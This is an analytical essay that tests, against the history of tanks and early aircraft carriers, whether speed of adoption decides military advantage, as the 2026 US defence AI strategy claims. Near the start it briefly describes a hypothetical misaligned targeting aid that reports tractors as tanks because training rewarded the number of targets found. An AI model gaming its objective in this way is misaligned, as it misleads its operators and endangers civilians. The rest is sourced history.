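# Does speed of adoption decide military advantage? The historical record and the case for racing on AI

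## The claim that speed wins, and how past cases can test it

A first-mover advantage in war is the benefit a force gets from having a new technology before its rivals, beyond the benefit of having it at all. Belief in such an advantage now guides American policy on artificial intelligence (AI). On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior officials and commanders a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". When he launched the strategy in Texas, he said "Speed wins; speed dominates", as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy told the department to manage adoption rates and cycle time, the time between one version of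 a system and the next, as "decisive variables". Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Alignment, in AI research, is the match between what a system pursues and what the people who build and use it intend. A misaligned targeting aid may be accurate enough to tell a tractor from a tank and still report the tractor as a tank, because its developers rewarded it in training for the number of targets it found. Testing before use is one of the main ways to catch such a fault, and Hegseth wants to clear away "blockers" in test and evaluation, as well as in data sharing, contracting and hiring. He never defines "imperfect alignment", and a reader could take it to mean incomplete agreement among rules and branches before a system enters service, though the technical sense is the usual one where AI is the subject. In either sense, Hegseth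 accepts a greater chance of faulty systems to save time.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Speed wins" can mean several things, which justify very different amounts of risk. The most modest claim is that being late is dangerous. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, argues along these lines that American operational concepts assume superior technology and quicker decisions, so American forces are at risk if rivals field autonomous systems sooner and revise their countermeasures faster. A force can avoid that danger by adopting the weapon second, or by having a good countermeasure without the weapon itself.

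A bolder claim is that fielding a technology early gives a lasting edge. Hegseth writes of building on the lead the United States already has. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026), an analysis sympathetic to the strategy, describes a plausible path to leapfrogging China by learning and integrating faster and by discarding failures sooner. Some historians and political scientists doubt that such leads last. Tattar, in *Innovation and Adaptation in War*, argues that rivals soon imitate or counter a successful method of fighting, so its advantage disappears, and that a force that sacrifices flexibility for large-scale innovation may lose more than it gains. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, likewise describes military history as a long game of catch-up in which rivals copy the early winners.

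The boldest claim is that speed of adoption decides who wins. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the department's research and engineering, is quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* as saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era". A commentary from the US National Defense University, Annett's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, comes close to this claim, expecting differences in decision-making capability and speed to be decisive. But Annett means how fast a force decides once it has AI, whereas Michael and Hegseth mostly mean how fast it gets AI. A force can be quick at one and slow at the other. An army might spend five years fitting a decision aid into its headquarters and then act faster than any rival, or install the same aid in a month and find that its officers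 ignore it.

Only the boldest claim comes close to supporting Hegseth's general rule about risk. If being late is merely dangerous, a force should hurry when it is behind and has time to test when it is not. If early fielding gives a lasting edge, haste has some value, but how much depends on how long the edge lasts and how much harm failures do along the way.

### From invention to effective use

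Discussions of speed also conflate several events that can be years apart. Invention is the discovery that a device or method works. First fielding is the date a working weapon or system first reaches combat units. Integration is the work of fitting it into doctrine (an armed force's agreed way of fighting, taught in its manuals and exercises), training, organisation, communications and supply. Effective use begins when the force first gets results it could not have got without the technology. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through the rest of that force or to other forces.

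An invention can go unused for years. In 1922 two engineers at a US Navy laboratory noticed that a ship on the Potomac disturbed a radio signal sent across the river, which is the principle of radar. The Navy rejected their proposal to develop it, and rejected them again eight years later when they found that the method also detected aircraft, according to RealClearWorld's *How the U.S. Military Can Win the Innovation Race* (2020). Analysts at the Foreign Policy Research Institute see the same pattern in the Pentagon's later history, and think its trouble has usually been adopting inventions rather than making them.

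The German 88-millimetre gun is a plainer example of the stages happening at different times. Engineers began designing it in 1928 to shoot down aircraft, and the German forces fielded it for that purpose. In 1937 an army review of anti-tank weapons dismissed the idea of using it against tanks. According to *Tactical Innovation in the Military* (Greco, 2025), this changed in 1938, when a front-line battery turned its guns on tanks. The gun had already been in service for years, and the new use did not come from a rush to adopt it. The battery's improvisation gave Germany an effective use that its planners had ruled out the year before, and the integration (manuals, ammunition, crews who expected to fight tanks) had to come afterwards. The date the 88 entered service therefore does not show when Germany gained the use that made the gun famous.

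Different countries can also lead at different stages. *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin, 2017) summarises Dima Adamsky's comparison of the United States, the Soviet Union and Israel during the revolution in information technology. The Americans built the new battlefield systems. Soviet thinkers, whose country was the least able to keep up, were the first to recognise that such systems would change the character of war. The Israelis were the first to apply them directly, though only for narrow battlefield purposes. Adamsky attributes these differences to strategic culture, the habits of thought that each military brings to a technology. His comparison makes it hard to say which of the three was "first", and harder to say that being first in one respect carried over to the others.

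### The three-date test

A fair test of the claim therefore needs three dates for each technology: the date of first fielding, the date of effective use, and the date on which a rival copies the technology or counters it. The window of advantage is the time between the last two:

window of advantage = date of rival's copy or countermeasure − date of effective use

A copy counts from the day it gets results for the rival, since merely displaying a weapon gives no advantage to the imitator or the original owner. A countermeasure, meaning a weapon, tactic or device that cancels much of the technology's effect, counts from the day it does so in the field. If a rival both copies and counters the technology, the earlier date counts.

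An invented example shows why time is counted from effective use. In month 0, Country A rushes into service a drone that finds its own targets. Its crews have no manual, its artillery cannot receive the drone's reports, and most units stop using the drones after a run of false alarms. A fixes these problems and gets its first useful results in month 30. Country B spends longer on exercises with its gunners, fields a similar drone in month 12 and gets useful results in month 20.

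| | First fielding | Effective use | Rival's working copy | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | month 0 | month 30 | month 20 | none (20 − 30 = −10) |
| Country B | month 12 | month 20 | month 30 | 10 months |

A had the drone a year before B but never had a window of advantage, because B's drones had already been working for ten months when A's first worked. This result does not depend on B copying the drone. If B had instead built a jammer and had it ready in month 24, A would still have had no window, because the jammer would have arrived six months before A's drones first worked.

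Suppose instead that A had held its drone back for six months of training and joint exercises, fielded it in month 6 and got results in month 14. It would have fielded the drone later but used it effectively sooner, leaving a window of six months before B caught up. The numbers here are chosen to make that possible. In other circumstances early fielding is the quickest way to learn, because troops find faults that no exercise reveals, and then A's haste would have brought effective use forward. Which pattern is more common is a historical question, and past cases need to be checked for both the date of effective use and the rival's response. Fielding a weapon a month earlier lengthens the window if it also brings effective use a month nearer and does not speed up the rival's response. It may well speed up that response, since rivals can watch, capture and study a weapon once it is in the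 field.

James Wirtz wrote in Military Strategy Magazine in 2023 that Germany put jet aircraft and V-1 and V-2 missiles into service in the Second World War before any rival fielded an equivalent, but they had little effect on the war. He concludes that only combat reveals which innovations succeed.

Advocates of speed have a good reply to this, which Hegseth suggests when he asks for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Even if no single version of an AI system keeps its edge for long, a force that renews its systems quickly enough would move from one short period of advantage straight into the next. Suppose the enemy counters each version three months after it starts to work. A force that gets a new version working every two months is always ahead, while one that needs four months has no advantage for one month in every four. The test then applies to each version in turn, and the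 rate that matters is how often new versions start to work for the units that have them, which can differ from how often they arrive. Hegseth's best-known target, to have the latest commercial models in service within thirty days of public release, measures arrival. The Foreign Policy Research Institute proposes more relevant measures, including the time to first operational use, the time needed to withdraw a bad update, and how far one component's success spreads to the others.

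### What would count as evidence

A past case supports the claim that being late is dangerous if a force lacked the technology, or a counter to it, and suffered losses that an earlier start would have prevented. A case weakens the claim if a latecomer caught up before the gap did it much harm. This is the easiest of the three claims to confirm, but confirming it adds little support for the other two.

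Evidence that speed gives a lasting edge has to come from cases in which the leader stayed ahead for a long time because it started early, while a rival was trying to catch up. A long lead over a rival that had no interest in the technology, or no money for it, is weaker evidence. Short leads count against the claim, as do cases in which a later adopter got results first.

The claim that speed decides outcomes needs still more evidence. The faster adopter should tend to win even when the slower one had more men, more factories or better-trained troops, and it should have its lead during the decisive fighting. A ten-month lead in peacetime may make no difference, or it may deter a war that would then be missing from the historical record. Cases in which the pioneer lost, or in which the side that integrated the technology better won regardless of when it started, would count heavily against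 the claim.

Hegseth's sentence about alignment compares two risks, and the three dates measure only one of them. The other is the harm done by haste, such as weapons that failed, crews killed by their own equipment, and money and time spent on repairs. Some of the harm is harder to see. *Five Costs of Military Innovation*, by Lena Andrews and Julia Macdonald in War on the Rocks, borrows from business research the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Organisations that are good at trying new things tend to be worse at doing their existing work reliably, and moving resources to the new capability weakens older missions. So a rushed weapon could work as promised and still leave the force worse off.

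### What the cases cannot show

Victories have many causes. A side with the better weapon often also has more fuel, more allies or a better plan, and nobody can rerun the campaign with the weapon arriving a year later. With only eight or so cases, one unusual war can change the pattern, and no statistical method can fix that.

These cases are also famous, which is a problem because research on military innovation has mostly studied successes. Adam Grissom's 2006 survey of the field found that scholars in practice counted a change as an innovation only if it made a force more effective, and that hardly anyone thought of studying counterproductive ones. Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991), which helped set the field's agenda, left out clearly mistaken innovations. Rosen reported that he had searched hard for bad innovations in the American armed forces and found no clear-cut example.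 Griffin notes that almost all of this research comes from serving or former officers, defence think tanks and academics close to military education. These people have a practical interest in making change succeed, which may help to explain the neglect of failures. More recently, Kuo's *Dangerous Changes* (2022) has studied innovations that weaken a force as a subject in their own right.

The bias matters here because if ten forces hurry ten weapons into service and historians write up only the two that worked, haste will look wise. There are many abandoned projects. An article in War on the Rocks lists the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s, fighters that hung from a trapeze beneath a larger aircraft, and nuclear-powered bombers. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) covers later ones. Sheila Widnall, a former US Air Force secretary, suggested that the airborne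 laser might belong in the same class as the atomic bomb, but the programme went into storage in December 2011. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun and cancelled it in 2021, when the barrels wore out too fast and ships could not supply enough power. The forecasts for the rail gun were wrong, but trials exposed its problems before any fleet went to sea depending on it.

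Relying on famous cases can also bias the record the other way, making haste look worse than it was. Rushed weapons that broke down make good stories, while those that worked may not be studied at all.

The historical record is still useful. The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of forces that had the same technology in the same period but adopted it at different speeds and in different ways. The tank comes close to allowing this comparison. Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916, and by 1940 the British, French and German armies had all had time to decide what to use them for.

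## Tanks, 1916–1942

### Flers, 1916

Britain developed the tank to cross trenches, crush barbed wire and destroy the machine guns that had stopped its infantry on the Western Front. The army first sent tanks into battle on 15 September 1916, in an attack on the villages of Flers and Courcelette during the Battle of the Somme, for which it had earmarked 49. Sources differ on how many fought, but every count is less than half of the 49. According to The Tank Museum's *Tanks at Flers*, 32 reached the start line and 18 went into action, while the others broke down or got stuck in shell holes and trenches. The official history, quoted in The Spectator (1956), gives 36 at the start and fewer than a dozen that helped to capture anything. The National Army Museum gives 15 entering no-man's-land, and a thesis, *The evolution of British tactical and operational tank doctrine and training*, gives 21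 in action. Part of the disagreement is over what to count, since about half of the 18 never caught up with the infantry and only cleared out Germans whom the advance had left behind.

The attack took both villages and gained about 2,500 yards, but there was no breakthrough, and Jankowski judges in *The first tanks and the Battle of Somme* that the tanks made scarcely any difference. Haste was part of the reason. Most of the immediate subordinates of Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, had not heard of tanks until the month before. Many crewmen had never seen a battle, and one gunner recalled little or no co-operation with the infantry. The tanks also did some harm. They were so slow that they had to set off ahead of the infantry, so the artillery left lanes free of shellfire for them, and History of War's *Battle of Flers-Courcelette, 15-22 September 1916* notes that some of the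 strongest German positions lay in those lanes. Where a tank broke down, the infantry walked towards machine guns that the artillery had not shelled.

Ernest Swinton, an army officer and one of the tank's main promoters, had foreseen the trouble seven months earlier. In a paper of February 1916, he argued that tanks would succeed mainly through novelty and that no later attack would have the same chance. He wanted the army to keep them secret until it could launch them all with the infantry in one operation, rather than use them "in driblets" as the factories turned them out. Haig overruled his staff when they made a similar case. Winston Churchill, who had found navy money for the early experiments, complained that his "land battleships" had been "let off prematurely and on a petty scale" (Frost 2007, *Churchill and the Tank (2)*). According to the National Army Museum, some tank officers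 came to agree with him.

Haig's defenders are only partly right that nobody could have worked out in advance how to combine slow, unreliable machines with infantry, artillery and aircraft. Swinton's paper already contained much of what the tank force later listed as lessons. He had written that field guns would knock tanks out, that crews must study the ground beforehand, that tanks needed wireless and telephone cable, and that British artillery should concentrate on the German guns. The army did learn from battle how often tanks failed and what one could do when it worked, and one officer called Flers "a very valuable try-out". Eleven days after the first attack, a single tank with infantry behind it cleared nearly 1,500 yards of trench near the village of Gueudecourt in under an hour. The British took 370 prisoners and had five casualties.

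Flers also convinced Haig of the tank's value, and he asked the War Office for a thousand. But the poor debut misled the German High Command into thinking the tank had no future, as Jankowski points out. German engineers began building their own tanks only in the spring of 1917, and the first ones reached the front in March 1918. Fielding tanks early seems to have slowed Germany's response, though by luck, since Haig did not intend the debut to go badly.

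The French tried something close to waiting for a larger force. In April 1917 they used 128 tanks in their first tank attack, on the river Aisne. They lost 32 on the first day, and the offensive halted after some 600 yards. This isn't a fair test of Swinton's approach, because he wanted both numbers and surprise, and German gunners had by then known about tanks for seven months. But it does suggest that larger numbers would have changed little without surprise or training with the infantry.

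### Cambrai and Amiens

At Cambrai on 20 November 1917, fourteen months after Flers, the British army achieved results that would have been impossible without tanks. It used 476 of them, 378 for fighting and the rest for supply, wireless and clearing wire. The ground was firm and had little shell damage. More than 1,000 guns held their fire until the attack began, because firing earlier to find the range would have warned the defenders. The German trenches were over 12 feet wide in places and the tanks could span only 10, so each tank carried a bundle of brushwood to drop in and drive across. Tanks worked in threes, one to keep down German fire and two to lead infantry through the wire, and the infantry rehearsed with them beforehand. The British advanced about five miles and took more than 4,000 prisoners in a day.

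The 51st Division attacked the village of Flesquières in its own formation, and its tanks drew ahead of its infantry. German field guns knocked out many of the tanks as they came over the crest. Because no infantry followed close behind, the machine-gunners in the village recovered and held out until nightfall. The neighbouring divisions, which had stayed close to their tanks, had moved on. This is limited evidence, and Flesquières may have had better defenders, but it is the closest the First World War comes to a test of combined arms, meaning tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft trained to support one another in the same action.

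The success did not last. The Tank Corps had no reserve, its crews were exhausted, and the fresh infantry who arrived had never trained with tanks. On 30 November the Germans counter-attacked and recovered much of the ground.

At Amiens, on 8 August 1918, a larger and better force attacked in much the same way, by surprise and without a bombardment. The front moved by up to seven and a half miles on the first day, and the German general Erich Ludendorff later called it the "black day" of the German army, as 1914-1918-online recalls. But the number of tanks in action fell quickly:

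| Date (August 1918) | British tanks in action |
|---|---|
| 8th | about 430 |
| 9th | 145 |
| 10th | 67 to 85 |
| 11th | 38 |

The figures for the first and last days are from Blaber's *Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (2015), and the higher one for the 10th is from The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens*. 1914-1918-online gives six working tanks by the 12th, which makes the collapse look more complete than it was. Blaber cites a return for the following week that lists 738 tanks in France as fit to fight, 250 of them of an obsolete type. Most of the missing tanks were under repair. Between 8 August and 27 September the army sent 582 tanks for salvage and found only 14 beyond repair.

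Rushed production had made the shortage worse. The Tank Corps's commander complained in April 1918 that new tanks were arriving without spare parts, and his superior in London blamed Churchill, the minister of munitions, for pushing to complete tanks at the expense of parts. By October the General Staff was asking for fewer tanks, each with proper spares. Yet Haig, who thought he could win that year, had told a visitor in September that the army should not wait for a perfect design. Heat and exhaust fumes also wore crews out in about eight hours, after which they needed two days' rest.

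Tank losses also depended on tactics. On 9 August at Framerville, where riflemen shot at the German gunners as soon as they came into view, only one of 13 tanks was hit. The next day 43 tanks attacked in daylight without smoke after orders arrived late, and 23 took direct hits. German anti-tank defences grew stronger from late August, and Blaber finds that the share of tanks knocked out in action rose from around 25 per cent in August to around 40 per cent in September. Blaber describes the tank in the last months of the war as a useful auxiliary that was too scarce and fragile to set the pace of the advance. At the armistice Germany had only 45 front-line tanks, against 3,500 on the Allied side. The Allied lead was large, but Germany had hardly tried to compete, and the Allies also had more men, guns and food.

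### How Britain lost its lead

Britain came out of the First World War with more experience of tanks than any other country, and its tank enthusiasts concluded that tanks needed to be faster. J. F. C. Fuller, a staff officer of the Tank Corps, drew this lesson from Amiens. On 8 August, one light tank with a crew of three got behind the German lines there, scattered the gunners of a battery and shot up transport columns for hours before it caught fire. Attaching light tanks to the cavalry had failed, because horses outran them on the march and could not follow them under fire. Fuller thought that a tank averaging ten miles an hour with a range of a hundred miles could have cut off a large part of the German army that day.

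The all-tank doctrine grew from such examples. Its supporters held that tanks should fight in large formations of their own, like warships, relying on speed and their own guns for protection. Infantry and towed artillery, which could not keep up, would follow later to occupy the ground. Similar ideas appealed to others in the British army. According to HistoryNet, a charge by mounted troops at Beersheba in Palestine in 1917 encouraged visions of small, fast forces striking an enemy's flanks, an idea that cavalrymen and tank men could share. Many Ottoman soldiers at Beersheba had left their rifle sights set for long range and fired over the riders' heads.

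Money was short. From 1919 the government planned on the assumption that there would be no major war for ten years, and the army made its small Tank Corps permanent only in 1923. It nonetheless ran the most advanced trials in the world:

- **1927.** The army assembled an Experimental Mechanised Force of tanks, armoured cars, motorised machine-gunners, artillery and engineers on Salisbury Plain. It outmanoeuvred a larger force of infantry and cavalry. Aberystwyth University's *From Matildas to MBTs* credits these exercises with showing that tanks could be the main part of an attack. They also showed that vehicles of very different speeds were hard to keep together. Sceptics discounted the victory, since the opposing infantry had few means of stopping a tank.
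- **1928.** The force, now called the Armoured Force, met the same trouble with mixed columns. One possible conclusion was that infantry and guns needed better vehicles. Many tank officers concluded instead that infantry and guns held tanks back. The army dissolved the force, arguing that it had learned what it could from existing equipment.
- **1931.** A brigade made up only of tanks manoeuvred under radio control, which was a real advance in command.
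- **1934.** The new permanent tank brigade joined a motorised infantry brigade in a raid behind an opposing division. The infantry and tanks had barely trained together, the rules of the exercise restricted their movements, and the raid failed. Tank enthusiasts blamed the rules and the umpires, with some justice, while conservatives took the failure as proof that armoured forces could not do what their supporters promised.

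Both sides could therefore avoid the plainest reading of the 1934 exercise, that tanks and infantry needed long practice to work together. The generals became less willing to try a mixed force, and the tank brigade's commander, Percy Hobart, became more convinced that tanks should fight by themselves.

Tank design followed the same split. When rearmament money arrived in the later 1930s, the army could not get a tank that was both fast and well armoured. It ordered slow, heavy "infantry tanks" to support attacks on foot and fast, thinly armoured "cruiser tanks" to exploit a breakthrough. The last prewar version of the armoured division, in 1939, had six tank regiments in two brigades but only one battalion of motorised infantry, which left few soldiers to hold ground or clear anti-tank guns out of villages. According to Aberystwyth University, Britain had only 143 infantry and cruiser tanks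 in September 1939, and its first two Matilda IIs, the best of these models, had just left the factory.

### Germany and the fall of France

The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to own tanks. Its army kept a method of attack from 1918 in which small groups of infantry with their own light guns and mortars bypassed strong points, artillery fired short and precise bombardments, and junior leaders made their own decisions. A 1921 manual made these principles central to training. Tanks had played almost no part in the method, and a German order of 1918 had told infantry to advance independently of tanks and stay at least 160 yards away from them. The interwar army studied foreign trials and tested tanks secretly in the Soviet Union. From 1935 it added tanks to a method that already worked by forming panzer divisions, which put tanks, artillery, engineers, anti-tank guns and several battalions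 of motorised infantry under one command.

Germany's success with tanks owed more to its armoured branch training with other arms than to the branch being separate. Isegoria's *When Failure Thrives*, a blog extract, argues that a separate organisation could exploit tanks fully where older branches would have held them back, but Britain had a separate tank corps too, and had formed it many years earlier. The Dupuy Institute, summarising the military historian Trevor Dupuy, cites the German system of 1940 as an example of a general rule that new weapons change warfare only once an army has built them into a tactical system with its other weapons.

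Germany attacked in the west on 10 May 1940 with about 2,500 tanks, more than half of them light models with machine guns or small cannon. France alone had over 3,000 on that front, many with thicker armour and better guns, and its allies had several hundred more. Radio helped the Germans make better use of their smaller force. In 1918 the British had found wireless so unreliable that they considered a messenger on horseback the safest way to send a message. By 1940 nearly every German tank had at least a receiver, and commanders could redirect a division from near the front. Most French tanks had no radio, and in many the commander also had to load and aim the gun. British tanks did carry radios, so radio alone cannot explain Germany's victory.

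The British had their best moment on 21 May near Arras, where about 18 Matilda IIs led a counter-attack. The standard German anti-tank gun could not penetrate their armour, and the attack caused a panic that the divisional commander, Erwin Rommel, had to calm in person. He stopped the tanks with field artillery and 88-millimetre guns, a type that a battery had used against tanks in 1938. The British had too little infantry and artillery to follow up the attack. It helped to gain time for the evacuation from Dunkirk, but the army left behind practically all the armoured vehicles it had sent to France. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

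### The desert and the Soviet Union

British armour did well in North Africa in the winter of 1940–41, when a small force destroyed an Italian army, but it did badly against the Germans for more than a year. In the offensive of June 1941 the British lost about 90 tanks and the Germans a dozen. In November the British attacked again with a large advantage in numbers, but they sent their armoured brigades in different directions and lost hundreds of tanks in a few days. They eventually won that battle, largely because infantry and artillery kept fighting and the Germans ran short of supplies. In May and June 1942, at Gazala in Libya, they again had more tanks than Rommel but lost the battle and the port of Tobruk.

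German tanks usually drew British ones towards a line of hidden anti-tank guns, including the 88. The British tanks' 2-pounder guns had no explosive shell suited to hitting gun crews, so the tanks could do little without artillery and infantry beside them. Equipment was part of the problem. East (2020), in *Anglo-American Responses to German War Technology in World War II*, sees British and American tank technology as lagging behind Germany's through much of the war, and the British shipped many Crusader cruiser tanks without proper testing. Equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because the British still lost at Gazala, where they had American Grant tanks with a 75-millimetre gun, which crews thought a match for the panzers. In 1942 the army replaced one of the two tank brigades in each armoured division with an infantry brigade.

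The Soviet Union created large mechanised formations in the early 1930s, ahead of Germany, and by June 1941 it had the world's largest tank fleet, with more than 20,000 tanks. Germany invaded with about 3,500. Most of the Soviet tanks were light models from the early 1930s, many derived from British and American designs, and thousands needed repairs for which there were no parts. Only around 1,500 were the new T-34s and KVs, which German guns struggled to stop. The Red Army had lost most of its tanks by the end of the year. One cause was that early mass production had left it with designs that aged quickly. Stalin had also executed Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the leading Soviet advocate of armoured warfare, along with many other officers, and the army had broken up its big tank formations in 1939 and was hurriedly rebuilding them when the Germans attacked.

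### Kuo, Searle and the British failure

Britain's lead of more than twenty years had become a liability, which Kuo explains with a theory of harmful innovation. Kuo argues in the dissertation *Military Magic* that the danger is greatest when a state's commitments outgrow its resources. Senior officers who cannot meet their obligations by ordinary means then gamble on a new capability, taking money and men from existing ones without clear evidence that the new one works. In battle, the force is too specialised in one tool, cannot do its job with that tool alone, and has to relearn older methods under fire. One of the dissertation's three tests of the theory compares British and German armour in the desert.

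The British case broadly fits. The empire's commitments grew in the 1930s while the army had a lower funding priority than the navy and the air force. The division with one infantry battalion looks overspecialised, and the 1942 reorganisation looks like relearning. Tuck (2023), drawing on Kuo, describes British doctrine as radical and forward-looking but unsuited to the war the army had to fight, because it emphasised tanks too much.

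The most direct challenge to Kuo's view that the army innovated too boldly comes from Searle (2023), *The Great Doctrine Disaster*, which argues that the army had a sound innovation and dropped it. Searle examined British armoured doctrine manual by manual and found it coherent and innovative until 1935. Then the army suppressed a new manual, *Tank Training*, and chose to mechanise its cavalry regiments rather than expand the Royal Tank Corps. It also stopped co-ordinating the manuals of its different branches and issued scattered pamphlets instead.

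The timing gives Searle a good argument. The Experimental Force of 1927 was a mixed force, and if official doctrine was still sound in 1934, the pressure of commitments had not yet ruined it. But that pressure began to rise around 1935, with Japan in Manchuria and Hitler in power, so a defender of Kuo could blame the muddle of the later 1930s on an overstretched army in a hurry. The two accounts differ most over whether the all-tank idea ever took hold. According to Aberystwyth University, the army rejected the theories of Fuller and his ally Basil Liddell Hart because they cost too much and because senior officers disliked both men. That seems right about the army as a whole, which never built the large tank force they wanted. But the few armoured formations it did build had close to the proportion of tanks to infantry that the all-tank school had asked for. Kuo is more persuasive about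 the result, though Searle better explains how the army arrived at it.

Germany fits the theory less well than it seems to. Its resources for armour grew fast after 1935, and it added panzer divisions to an army that kept its infantry and artillery, as Kuo would expect of a successful innovator. But its ambitions grew even faster than its resources. In May 1940 it had ten panzer divisions, while most of the army walked and relied on horses for supplies. A state can evidently innovate well while overextended, at least for a few years.

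### How much the German lead was worth

Advocates of speed, including some who write about AI, have a strong example in the fall of France. The French army formed its first heavy armoured divisions only in January 1940 and was still assembling the last of them when the Germans attacked. It was perhaps a year or two behind and was defeated before it could catch up. Germany had fewer tanks, but a short lead at the decisive moment was enough for it to win.

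| | First fielding | Effective use | Rival's working copy or countermeasure | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against Germany | September 1916 | November 1917 | none before November 1918 | 12 months, to the armistice |
| Germany against France | October 1935 | September 1939 | none before June 1940 | 9 months, to France's defeat |
| Germany against Britain | October 1935 | September 1939 | October 1942 | 37 months |

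The dates for Germany mark the first panzer divisions and the invasion of Poland, and October 1942 marks the start of the British victory at El Alamein in Egypt. Taking the rising tank losses of September 1918 as evidence of a working German countermeasure would shorten Britain's window to ten months.

But the Germans were not first to field the tank, and their panzer divisions took four years to reach a battlefield. They did train complete formations faster than France did. Hitler wanted to invade in the west in November 1939, but bad weather and reluctant generals delayed the attack until May 1940. The army spent the winter correcting faults that the Polish campaign had exposed, and replaced its original plan with the thrust through the Ardennes that cut the Allied armies in two. That plan, and the French decision to send their best reserves into the Low Countries, did as much as the panzers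 to decide the campaign.

After 1940, Germany's advantage in tank warfare won battles but not the war. The Channel gave Britain time to recover, and distance did the same for the Soviet Union. Both learned to combine tanks with other arms, while their factories and America's outproduced Germany's. By 1943 Germany was hurrying to catch up, and it sent the Panther tank into battle before correcting its faults, largely to match the Soviet T-34.

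## Aircraft carriers, 1918–1944

Britain invented the aircraft carrier within two years of sending the first tanks into battle, and it lost its lead in carriers as it had in tanks. The American and Japanese navies overtook it, and each practised with carriers for about twenty years before they fought each other with them.

### The British start

In the First World War navies wanted aircraft mainly to scout and to spot for battleships, watching where shells fell and radioing corrections to gunners who could not see that far. Some British airmen also wanted to attack ships. In September 1917 Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the main British fleet, asked for eight carriers to launch 120 torpedo bombers against the German fleet, according to *From Auxiliary to Weapon* (2015), a comparison of the British and Japanese navies. The Admiralty did not fully support him.

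It did approve something smaller. On 19 July 1918 seven Sopwith Camel fighters, each able to carry four light bombs, took off from HMS Furious to attack the airship base at Tondern, 80 miles away in what is now Denmark. One turned back with engine trouble. The other six surprised the defenders and burned two Zeppelins in their shed, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, whereas two earlier floatplane raids had achieved nothing useful. None of the six landed on the ship, whose funnel and bridge stood between a take-off deck at the front and a landing deck at the back. Two came down in the sea near the fleet, three pilots landed in Denmark, and one drowned. Two months later the Royal Navy put HMS Argus into service, with a clear full-length deck for both take-off and landing. The war ended before Argus could launch a strike.

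The Royal Navy lost its aircraft on 1 April 1918, when the government merged the naval air service, with its 55,000 people and almost 3,000 aeroplanes, into the new Royal Air Force (RAF). The Admiralty was preoccupied with German submarines and put up little opposition, according to *Introduction of Aircraft Carriers into the Royal Navy* (Tritten, 1994). Most of the navy's experienced airmen went to the RAF, whose chief, Hugh Trenchard, was more interested in bombing industrial cities than in naval aviation.

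A 1924 compromise let the navy supply up to 70 per cent of the pilots for carrier aircraft, but the RAF still owned the aircraft. For most of a decade, no naval pilot in the carrier force could rise above lieutenant, a rank that commanded about six aircraft. Richard Bell Davies, the senior airman on Furious at the time of the Tondern raid, tried from his post at the Admiralty to work directly with the RAF's coastal branch. The air staff protested, and in 1926 the prime minister backed a ban on such contact. The British navy's 1925 manual put reconnaissance first among the tasks of aircraft in a sea battle. In Japan, pioneer airmen sat on the navy's planning committees and moved in and out of its headquarters. In 1928, Japanese doctrine made attacking the enemy's main fleet the purpose of naval aircraft.

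The RAF was only part of the problem. After bombing trials in 1923, Bell Davies himself was unwilling to accept that aircraft might destroy battleships. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) points out that the early start did harm too. Britain had built four carriers before anyone understood what sustained flying from a ship required, and it could not afford to replace them. They carried few aircraft, which shaped aircraft design and tactics, so the navy was learning "the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". War experience had also convinced British officers that aircraft were for finding the enemy and spotting for the guns, and they saw little reason to question this.

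### How the US Navy learned

In February 1921 Rear Admiral William Sims, president of the US Naval War College, told Congress that the British were ahead in the air "to an extraordinary degree". The United States then had no carrier. Its first, USS Langley, was a converted coal ship that did not launch an aircraft until October 1922.

While they waited for ships, officers at Newport fought battles with models on a floor, under rules that set each ship's speed, guns and resistance to damage. The Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, founded in 1921, supplied figures for the aircraft, and the college revised its rules using results from exercises at sea. Van Tol writes that officers concluded from these games that a carrier strikes in pulses, because its aircraft leave together and must all come back to refuel. They also concluded that a fleet should get as many aircraft as possible into the air and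 strike first, starting with the enemy's carriers.

The games could mislead. *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021) reconstructs one from January 1925, using the college's records. An American fleet with two large carriers met a British fleet with six small ones and about the same number of aircraft. Bombs put both American flight decks out of use while all six British carriers kept working, and the staff recommended building several small carriers. In 1927 a Navy board proposed five, of a design that van Tol calls unsatisfactory. The Navy built only one, USS Ranger, before it returned to larger ships. If it had moved faster, it might have ended up with five ships of that design.

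How much the games mattered is disputed. Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, thinks their contribution to the carrier fleet was enormous and perhaps decisive. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war, said in 1960 that only the Japanese suicide attacks had surprised those who had played them. But Nimitz was a former student paying tribute, and the confusion of American carrier battles in 1942 makes his claim hard to take literally. The firmest evidence for the games comes from one officer who applied them on a real ship.

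### Deck parks and barriers

Joseph Reeves, who had run the tactics department at Newport, took charge of Langley's aircraft in 1925. He was convinced that a carrier's power depended on how many aircraft it could have in the air at once. Langley then carried only about a dozen, because the crew had to clear the deck after each landing by taking the aircraft down to the hangar on a lift. The size of the hangar therefore limited how many aircraft the ship could carry, and the speed of the lift limited how many could land before the last ones ran out of fuel.

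Reeves changed the sequence:

1. An arriving aircraft caught a wire with a hook and stopped within the rear part of the deck.
2. Crewmen freed the hook and lowered a barrier of wires across the middle of the deck. They rolled the aircraft forward over it and raised the barrier again.
3. The next aircraft could land at once. If its hook missed every wire, it ran into the barrier, which kept it from ploughing into the aircraft parked ahead.
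4. Crews refuelled and rearmed the parked aircraft in the open, without using the lift.
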